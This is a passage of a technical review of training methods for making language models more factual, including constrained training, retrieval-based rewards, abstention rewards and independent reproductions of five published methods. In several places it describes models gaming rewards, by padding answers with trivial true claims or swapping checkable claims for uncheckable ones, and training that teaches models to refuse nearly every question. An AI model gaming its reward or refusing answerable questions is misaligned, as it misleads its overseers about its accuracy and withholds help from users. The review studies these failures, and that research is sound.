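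Kruszewski and colleagues studied the difference on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A model trained on the reward alone solved more problems than the original at the first attempt, but the original caught up once both had about 16 attempts. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. Models trained with objectives closer to CDPG's solved the most problems within 256 attempts, but improved less at the first attempt. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) compared four measures of distance on thirteen tasks, including factual consistency in summaries. None was best on every task, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, an intermediate measure, often did better than the one CDPG uses.

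### Errors by the checker

A proof checker such as Lean practically never accepts a wrong proof, but no program can check factual claims in conversation that reliably. Suppose that 60 of every 100 replies from the pretrained model are false, and that the checker passes 10% of false replies and rejects 10% of true ones. It then passes 6 false replies and 36 true ones. Even a model that enforces the constraint perfectly will state a falsehood in 6 out of 42 replies, or 1 in 7. In general, if the checker passes a share $f$ of false replies and a share $t$ of true ones, then

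$$\text{false share of passing replies} = \frac{h f}{h f + (1-h)\, t}$$

A soft penalty runs into the same limit. With this checker, $\beta = 0.1$ would leave 14% of replies false, not 0.007%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same limit for systems that generate many answers and submit one that passes a checker. More attempts do not help, because they do not make the checker less likely to pass a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) also make this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

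The share of false replies among those that pass the checker depends heavily on how often the pretrained model is wrong. With the same checker, that share is about 1 in 22 if the model errs 30% of the time, but half if it errs 90% of the time. A constraint therefore gives the least assurance on the questions the model most often gets wrong.

Checkers tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If two checkers' mistakes were independent, requiring both to pass a reply would reduce the false share from 14% to about 2%.

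The figure of 1 in 7 also assumes that the trained model matches $a \times b$. Under that distribution, false replies that pass the checker keep their original proportion to the true replies that pass. A model trained on the reward alone can do worse, because it may shift towards whatever kind of false reply the checker accepts.

### Where the trained model can still fail

Even with a perfect checker, the trained model may not match the target. After CDPG training, about 30% of translations still failed the constraint. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) explain that fine-tuning cannot remove every failure because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. Any reply that was possible before fine-tuning therefore remains possible afterwards.

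They also prove that, in some cases, no efficient model that writes one token at a time can match $a \times b$ exactly. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. For example, a pretrained model might write a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, with a checker that passes only correct solutions. A model that matched the target would have to avoid every puzzle that has no solution, so it would have to determine whether a solution exists before writing one.

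Their remedy is to train first and then resample until a reply passes. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model had to include the word "amazing" in a short text. Without training, one text in 435 passed. After training with a similar algorithm, 41.6% passed, so resampling took between two and three attempts on average, and every text delivered met the constraint. For the French translations, the same combination would take about 1.4 attempts instead of 167 if all sentences were equally hard.

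The model can also fail on new prompts. CDPG minimises an average over its training contexts, and that average can be good even if the model nearly always fails in some of them. The 5,000 new sentences in the translation test came from the same parliamentary records as the training sentences, so the test does not measure how well the training carries over to other kinds of text. Resampling would still catch these failures but would need more attempts.

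The method also fails if the model never produces a true answer, because $Z(x)$ is then zero and the target is undefined. If true answers are possible but rare, few replies sampled in training pass. For instance, if the model can only guess at a person's birthday, there is a 92% chance that 32 guesses are all wrong. Kruszewski and colleagues likewise conclude that this kind of training reweights the pretrained model's existing abilities and does not create new ones.

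Developers can reduce this problem by having the constraint accept "I don't know" as well as the correct date. If the pretrained model answers "I don't know" 2% of the time and otherwise guesses a date at random, the target distribution gives "I don't know" a probability of 88%. The remaining 12% goes to the correct date, which the model could only learn separately for each person.

### Constrained decoding

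Another way to enforce a constraint is to let the model write only replies that satisfy it. *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) does this for a calendar assistant. When a user asks "Do I have any meetings tomorrow?", the assistant translates the question into a small program and runs it on the calendar. Handwritten rules then turn the program and its result into a grammar, a compact description of every reply the assistant may give. One rule produces sentences of the form "I found [number] event [date]. It's [event]", and others provide different ways to describe the date and the event.

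A language model writes the reply, and at each step a parser removes every next word that could not lead to a complete sentence in the grammar. The rules keep the reply factual and leave its style to the language model. The grammar may allow a true but awkward reply such as "I found 2 event on Monday", but the language model is likely to assign a higher probability to a more natural one.

The researchers fine-tuned a model of 220 million parameters on 8,938 examples and had crowdworkers judge 297 replies from each system:

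| | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Language model alone | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Language model with the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference replies | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

Nearly a fifth of the language model's replies contained false statements when it ran on its own, even though the correct result was in its input. With the grammar, its replies were about as truthful as the reference replies, which scored below 100% because of flawed data, crowdworker mistakes and tied votes. The researchers also checked 100 replies from each system themselves and found false information in 19 from the language model alone and in none from the model with the grammar.

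However, replies that left out information rose from 3 to 11. When asked about events in the previous March, the constrained system answered only "Looks like it", while the unconstrained model had described the wrong event. Seven of the 11 omissions occurred where the unconstrained model had said something false. This is likely because the model assigned low probability to the true details, so once the grammar had ruled out the false ones, a short, vague reply became the most probable.

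Kim and colleagues point out that blocking words one at a time also doesn't reproduce $a \times b$. Suppose a model says "I have two dogs" 63% of the time, "I have two cats" 7% of the time and "I have a pair of cats" 30% of the time. If "dogs" is blocked, the model still starts with "I have two" 70% of the time and then always continues with "cats", so it says "I have two cats" 70% of the time. Under $a \times b$, it would give that reply only 19% of the time.

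The main drawback is that someone has to write the rules. Fang and colleagues needed 187 for questions about calendar events alone, and wrote them in a matter of hours. They could see both the training and the test examples while writing, and the rules do not cover the rest of the dataset. For MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about bookings and local information, they wrote 14 rules. All 100 of the constrained replies they checked agreed with the action the system had chosen, compared with 89 from an earlier neural system. An open conversation about Thierry Henry would be much harder, because no short list of rules covers everything a person might truthfully say about him.

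The guarantee also holds only if the rules describe the program's result correctly, and it does not cover whether the assistant understood the request. If speech recognition turns "Sarah Smith" into "Tara Smith", the assistant will book a meeting with the wrong person and truthfully report it. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend that replies repeat the details of what the assistant did, so that the user can notice the mistake.

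## Rewarding answers that no retrieved document contradicts

A web search and a second language model can check replies on almost any subject, including those that handwritten rules don't cover, though less reliably than the rules do. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used this kind of check as a training reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, calling it binary retrieval-augmented reward. The reward is 1 if the checker finds nothing in the answer that contradicts a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Only the checker is given the pages. The model being trained answers from memory, so the experiment concerns factuality, and hallucination here means a false statement.

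### From a chat prompt to a reward

The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4.1 selects prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, keeping those whose recorded reply contains checkable facts.
2. The researchers search Google with the recorded reply and store up to ten web pages for each prompt. They drop prompts with fewer than three pages.
3. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt.
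4. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages, each up to 512 tokens long.
5. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages together and looks for a contradiction. A single one anywhere in the answer makes the reward 0.

Storing the pages in advance avoids a web search for every answer, and checking the whole answer at once is two to four times as fast as splitting it into claims and checking each. Speed matters because training takes about 2,000 steps with 16 prompts each and produces roughly 256,000 answers. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Both were already general assistants, so the aim was to make them more factual without weakening their other abilities.

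### Comparing answers within a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that He and colleagues modified, turns these rewards into changes to the model. If the $n$ answers to a prompt have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. In full, the algorithm maximises

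$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of the answer, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single round. The last term is the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$.

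Suppose a user asks about Thierry Henry and the model writes a group of four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Henry was born in 1977 | 1 | +1 |
| I don't know much about Henry | 1 | +1 |
| Henry was born in 1977 and played for England | 0 | −1 |
| Henry was born in 1931 | 0 | −1 |

Training lowers the probability of the whole third answer, including its correct year. This evens out over many groups if "1977" appears more often in answers that pass. If only the first answer had passed, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group.

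### Results

For long answers, Chen and colleagues measured claim precision on prompts asking for biographies and descriptions of other real-world subjects. For short answers, they used PopQA, which has questions about subjects of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In the short-answer prompts, they told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

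They compared the new reward with four other ways of training the same model. Supervised fine-tuning used the most factual of eight answers to each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of a more and a less factual answer, collected before training. The other two runs used GRPO with a different reward, which was a language model's rating of overall quality in one and VeriScore, a form of claim precision, in the other. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by measuring how often a language model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference system, with a correction for length.

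| Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Continuous reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
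| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward had the lowest error rates and almost no effect on helpfulness. The abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, errors fell by 62% and 43%. The smaller model's error rate fell by similar amounts, from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short ones.

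The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The model therefore dropped about 16 of its 21 wrong claims and kept nearly all the correct ones. This is a clear improvement, because readers of the longer biographies had no way to tell the correct claims from the wrong ones, but the model did not learn to say anything new about these people.

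The figures for general ability need some caution, because Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any ability test fell by more than 10%, then reported results on the same tests. This partly guarantees a good result. The run with the continuous reward reached that limit after 1,000 steps and ended. Even so, training with the binary reward usually ran for twice as many steps without reaching it.

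### Binary and continuous rewards

A model can exploit the partial credit in a continuous reward by padding its answers. If nine of an answer's ten claims are supported, VeriScore gives it 0.9. Adding ten trivially true claims raises the score to 0.95 and leaves the error in place. Under the binary reward, both versions get 0, and only removing or correcting the false claim raises the reward. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in the model trained on VeriScore, which tended to write general statements where the other model gave details.

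The binary reward scores an answer with one error no higher than an answer with nine. It also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of not being contradicted, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time, but one with thirty passes only 21% of the time.

To test which part of the design matters, Chen and colleagues tried three hybrids. One gave a reward of 1 if VeriScore reached 0.5, another rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, and the third had the same checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. All three damaged helpfulness more than the original design did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward has to be binary and judge the answer as a whole. However, the first hybrid passes answers in which half the claims are unsupported, so it is much looser as well as claim-based. A version that required every claim to pass would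 have been a better comparison. *MARCH* (2026) uses something close to that for answers based on supplied documents, penalising the whole answer if any extracted claim disagrees with the checker's reading of the documents.

The continuous baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. The original version included terms for the number of supported claims and for relevance to the question, to prevent short or evasive answers, but Chen and colleagues describe no such terms in theirs.

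### A test by other researchers

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained five models with both rewards, as baselines for a method of their own. Their continuous reward included the terms for detail and relevance. The table shows average claim precision on five sets of prompts for long answers:

| Claim precision | Before training | Binary reward | Continuous reward |
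|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 62.6% | 63.0% |

The large gain did not reappear. On biographies, the binary reward lowered Qwen3-8B's precision from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Chen and colleagues had raised it from 23.8% to 54.2% for the same model. A score that combines precision with the number of supported claims barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.8 with the binary reward and to 65.2 with the continuous one. The two Llama models gained 4 to 7 points on the combined score, but only by making more supported claims, as their precision fell slightly.

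This is weak evidence against the method, because Luo and colleagues say little about how they trained the baselines. A KL penalty that was too strong, or a run that was too short, could explain why so little changed. They also had a stake in the comparison because it included their own method, which did better (70.8% precision for Qwen3-8B). Their method trains the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to write the answer from the reliable steps. Still, the original result now rests on one team's experiments. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with claim-based rewards for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, they also could not fully reproduce the results of several of those rewards.

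### Silence counts as agreement

Chen and colleagues describe the reward as 1 only for an answer that is "entirely factually correct", but the checker's instructions also allow a 1 for an answer containing information that is missing from the documents, as long as no document contradicts it. If the stored pages give Henry's year of birth but not his first teacher's name, an answer that invents a teacher earns 1, whereas one that gets the year wrong earns 0.

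The reward does not require support because search often fails to find a page that confirms a true statement, and the model would then be penalized for the search engine's failure. If the search returns only irrelevant pages, every answer in the group earns a reward of 1, and the prompt affects training only through the KL penalty. A reward for supported claims could push the model in an arbitrary direction when search fails this way.

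With this reward, training corrects errors mainly about well-documented facts. A model is most likely to be wrong about obscure details, which the retrieved pages are also least likely to cover. The researchers' search method probably makes this worse. They used the recorded reply as the query, so the stored pages may contain little about other aspects of the subject that the model's answer covers. A model could therefore raise its reward by replacing claims that the pages could contradict with claims that they don't cover.

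The test results suggest that the model did not invent obscure details on a large scale. In the evaluation of long answers, a claim counted as correct only if the retrieved text supported it, so such details would have raised the measured error rate. The evaluation also used different models from the reward, which makes the result less circular than those for control codes. If anything, the evaluation favoured the continuous reward, which also counts supported claims.

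### Why the model keeps answering

"I don't know" contradicts no document, so it always gets a reward of 1. An answer that is right with probability $q$ gets an average reward of $q$, which is never more than the reward for abstaining. A model that maximised this reward alone could refuse every question.

Only the KL penalty favours answering. At the optimum under such a penalty, two replies with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. Two invented questions show the effect, assuming a perfect checker and a $\beta$ small enough to remove nearly all wrong answers:

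| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, before training | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Familiar question, at the optimum | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar question, before training | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar question, at the optimum | 9% | 0% | 91% |

The ideal model answers what it knows and abstains otherwise, even though a right answer and a refusal earn the same reward. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation in words. This explanation requires a starting model that already says "I don't know" sometimes, which is one reason to begin with a model already trained as an assistant.

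The preference for answering is very slight, however. If the model refused the familiar question every time, its KL divergence from the reference model would be $\log 50$, or 3.9. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for Qwen3-8B, the penalty would be 0.004 points, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the check. Small imperfections in training could easily outweigh this penalty.

Qwen3-8B learned to abstain often, but mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. The shares of right answers below and of abstentions before training are calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

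| Qwen3-8B | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

The model's share of correct answers fell by 2.4 points on PopQA and 4.6 on GPQA. If it had chosen at random which questions to stop answering, the share would have fallen by about 10 and 13 points. When the researchers told it to guess rather than abstain, its accuracy was as high as before training (20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA), so it had not lost the ability to produce correct answers.

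With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), the model in this experiment wrote very short, uninformative answers, as the incentive would lead one to expect, and its AlpacaEval score fell. With $\beta = 0.003$, its answers stayed informative. Chen and colleagues do not name the model, but it was probably the 4-billion-parameter one, because they used 0.003 for that model in the main experiments. They used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which kept its AlpacaEval score. If so, a setting that works for one model can make another of the same family give uninformative answers, and developers have to find the right value by trial.

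### Paying less for an abstention

A developer can also build the preference for answering into the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, again with GRPO. They compared this with a reward that gave −1 to everything except a right answer. They call that reward binary too, but it counts an abstention as an error, whereas Chen and colleagues' binary reward counts it as a success.

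The reward for abstaining matters in a group of two answers, one wrong and one "I don't know". If both earn −1, neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention earns 0, its advantage is +1 and the wrong answer's is −1. When the group also contains a right answer, that answer has the highest advantage.

If the reward for abstaining is $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when $q - (1-q) > r$, that is, when the chance $q$ of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried four values of $r$ on Llama-3.1-8B. They used questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and included retrieved documents in the model's input.

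| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising $r$ from −1 to 0 halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than 4 points. Raising it further to +0.5 removed few more errors and lowered the share of right answers by another 6 points. The reward of Chen and colleagues corresponds to $r = +1$, since adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward does not change the advantages. At that value, answering never earns more reward than not answering, which is why their method depends so heavily on the KL penalty.

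Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, because it gives the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones. But that score is the same as the reward they trained on. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, with 51.6 points against 49.2. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning, and explicitly treats the reward for abstaining as a setting that the developer adjusts to control how often the model gives up.

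*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the value of abstaining to the difficulty of each question. It adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers among the attempted answers in a group. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, $\hat p$ is 0.25, and the advantage of an abstention rises from 0.38 to 0.88. If every attempted answer were right, the adjustment would lower that advantage by 1. The benefit is hard to see in the results. The adjusted version abstained more appropriately on 17 of 31 datasets and was more accurate on 11 of 24, about what chance would give. Each result also comes from a single training run.

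### When the penalty stops working

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, showed that a KL penalty can fail to keep a model answering. Suppose the model first decides whether to answer, and does so with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a raw score that training adjusts. Let $v_0$ be its value in the reference model and $m$ the average gain from answering rather than abstaining. The combined push on $v$ is

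$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. If training on many hard questions drives $p$ towards zero, the updates that should raise it again shrink too. The model then answers fewer easy questions too, because the same parameters control whether it answers any question.

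In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model received a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. On 500 questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

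Chen and colleagues' model still attempted 45% of PopQA questions after training, although by this reasoning their reward should be even more dangerous, because $m$ is never positive and so no question pushes the model towards answering. They trained on chat prompts, which mostly call for longer answers, and a model can improve such answers by dropping a claim without refusing. Che and colleagues made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and did not test refusals in free wording. They also built their training mixture so that answering everything would lose points. Answering everything may not lose points on Wei and colleagues' data, which could explain why their model did not collapse.

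GRPO adds another distortion because its division by the standard deviation can cancel the size of a penalty, as He and colleagues had found. Che and colleagues calculate that once the model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one attempt, that attempt's advantage depends only on whether it was right. The model then learns to answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, even if the stated penalty requires 80% confidence.

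Their remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

After training, the developer chooses a threshold and withholds answers whose confidence falls below it. The last part of the formula is highest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. It can't be used alone, because a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average by reporting 30% confidence, but could earn a full point by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Any $\alpha$ above 1 removes this incentive.

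With $\alpha = 2$, the share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same two figures reached 98% and 94%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state. Che and colleagues did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

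## Five factuality methods retrained on one model

Researchers usually test the training methods they design themselves, and they choose the model, the questions and the checker. Amatya and colleagues therefore rebuilt five methods for making chat models more factual, first in each method's original setting and then on one model with the same tests for all. Their October 2026 study is the first independent reproduction of the five. The trained models answer from memory, so the study measures factuality.

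### Learning from graded replies

Two of the methods, FLAME and FactAlign, apply a loss to replies that a checker has already graded.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) began with a pilot study that trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write biographies, using pairs of better and worse examples. Only 23.5% of the trained model's claims were correct when the better examples came from a system with retrieval and the worse ones from the model itself, compared with 41.6% when the model had written both. The retrieved text probably contained facts that the model did not know, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages guessing.

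FLAME therefore trains a model on its own replies. For each instruction that calls for facts, the model writes several replies and a checker computes the share of correct claims in each. The replies with the highest and lowest shares form a pair, unless they differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. Other pairs, chosen only by how well the replies follow instructions, keep the model helpful.

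The loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also served as a baseline for the binary reward. With $y^+$ for the better reply, $y^-$ for the worse one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, it is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the better reply and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.63. But the loss falls by the same amount if the better reply becomes half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the first ratio divided by the second. The lost probability then goes to other replies, which nobody has graded.

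*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels each reply as good or bad instead of using pairs. Its score, F1@100, is the harmonic mean of claim precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by 100, capped at 1. A reply with 60 supported claims out of 80 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6, which gives an F1@100 of 0.67. The threshold for a good reply is 0.75, so this one counts as bad.

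The loss is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). Write $r$ for the logarithm of the reply's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and $z_0$ for the average KL divergence between the two models. With equal weights for good and bad replies, the cost of a reply is

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) \;\text{ if it is good}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) \;\text{ if it is bad}$$

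Both losses lie between 0 and 1. A reply influences training most when $r$ is close to $z_0$, and its influence shrinks once the reply has become much more or much less likely than before.

FactAlign also applies the same loss to each sentence, given the sentences before it, and gives this term twice the weight. A sentence counts as good only if the checker finds support for all its claims. If a biography of Thierry Henry gives the right birthplace in one sentence and a wrong club in the next, the sentence term encourages the first and discourages the second. Because old replies soon stop resembling what the model writes, Huang and Chen collected new ones and repeated the training three times.

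In the main experiment, on a model with 2 billion parameters, F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5. Most of this gain came from longer answers. The number of claims per reply doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

### Rewarding new replies

The other three methods use reinforcement learning on replies that the model writes during training.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reward has three parts: 1 point for the right format or −1 for the wrong one, a score for the answer, and the share of factual claims in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports. The answer scores +2 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a refusal scores +1. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

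$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

This exceeds the 1 point for refusing only if $p$ is greater than 2/3. The credit for facts in the reasoning can shift that threshold. Amatya and colleagues describe the credit as going only to wrong answers. In that case, a wrong answer with half its facts supported loses fewer points, and answering has a higher expected score than refusing when $p$ is above 60%.

On hard questions, such a reward mostly teaches a model to refuse. Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 questions from SimpleQA. Training reduced wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%, but the number of right answers stayed at five. When they changed the score for a refusal to −1, 78.7% of answers were wrong.

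Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for long answers. Amatya and colleagues call their method FactGRPO. If an answer contains $T$ claims, of which web search supports $S$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, w$$

where $w$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. A reply in the wrong format gets −1. The second term rewards detail and the third helpfulness, including relevance to the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen why relevance needs a term of its own. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

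Their main model uses $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so padding can still raise the score, as it can with other rewards that give partial credit. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.48 on the first term. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises this to 0.73. Even if the judge then no longer favors the answer, the reward falls by only 0.1.

In the published experiment, however, the relevance term worked. With it, averaged over six sets of prompts, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer, and GPT-4o preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time (the win rate). Without it, precision reached 69.7% but the win rate was 43.5%. Adding a reward for detail, still without the relevance term, further increased precision and the number of supported claims but cut the win rate to 36.9%.

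Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tell the model in its prompt whether it is likely to know the answer. They ask the model each training question six times. If at least one answer is right, the model counts as having the knowledge, and if all six answers mean the same thing, it counts as honest. These two labels give four possible states $s$. A second model learns to predict the state, so that nobody has to ask each new question six times. The reward, which training maximises with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, is

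$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer is right}] + u(s)$$

where $u(s)$ is +2, +1, −1 or −2. Amatya and colleagues describe FAITH as rewarding appropriate refusals, but this formula does not. The value of $u(s)$ is the same for every answer to a given question, so a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer. Nor does the model see refusals in the fine-tuning that comes first, where the target is always the reference answer.

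Dong and colleagues measured precision on the questions the model knows. Averaged over their four datasets, FAITH scored about 10 points higher than plain fine-tuning. In their ablations, fine-tuning with the states in the prompt accounted for 8.2 of those points, the reward for 1.2 and a final retrieval step for 0.6.

### Reproduction in the original settings

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five sets of results:

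| Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in claim precision on biographies over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME, AlpacaEval win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.92% to 4.56% | 2.00% to 5.71% |
| FactGRPO, gain in claim precision on biographies | 21.2 points | 1.1 points |
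| FAITH, gain in precision from the reward | 1.20 points | 0.33 points |

For FLAME, they retrained all four of the original 70-billion-parameter models. Factuality training again gave better biographies than standard training, and its claim precision of 54.2% exceeded the published 47.9%. But the claim that factuality training does not reduce helpfulness did not hold, since the judge preferred FLAME's answers only 37.7% of the time. Part of the gap may come from using substitutes for the reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released, and for the original judge, which OpenAI had retired.

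The released FactAlign model did beat its starting model by 2.7 points, mainly because it made fewer unsupported claims. The failed retraining left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. Their own model trained without it also scored slightly below its starting model, at 61.3 compared with 61.7. The published gain therefore depends on data that has little to do with facts, perhaps because this data keeps the model from repeating itself.

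KnowRL's improvement reappeared in the released model, but it is an improvement in name only. Refusals rose from 10% to 93% of 500 questions, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two. The score rose because it counts only attempted questions. (Ren and colleagues' main results give a smaller rise on the same measure, from 2.09% to 2.81%.)

The results of training KnowRL from scratch depended heavily on the settings. By the end of four runs, the model refused 97% to 100% of questions. Two of these runs used the released settings, which have a learning rate ten times the paper's, and the other two skipped an initial round of fine-tuning. With the initial fine-tuning and the paper's learning rate, the model refused 0.2% of questions. A formatting error in the released code also hid part of the reasoning from the fact checker, but fixing it did not stop the refusals.

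The FactGRPO run is weak evidence of how the method performs with full training, because it lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, and the average reward hardly changed. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on other factual prompts, but the number of supported claims fell.

FAITH's reward improved precision on two of the four datasets. As expected from the reward formula, the model almost never refused a question, even though the state predictor classed 17% to 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the dataset.

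### All five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

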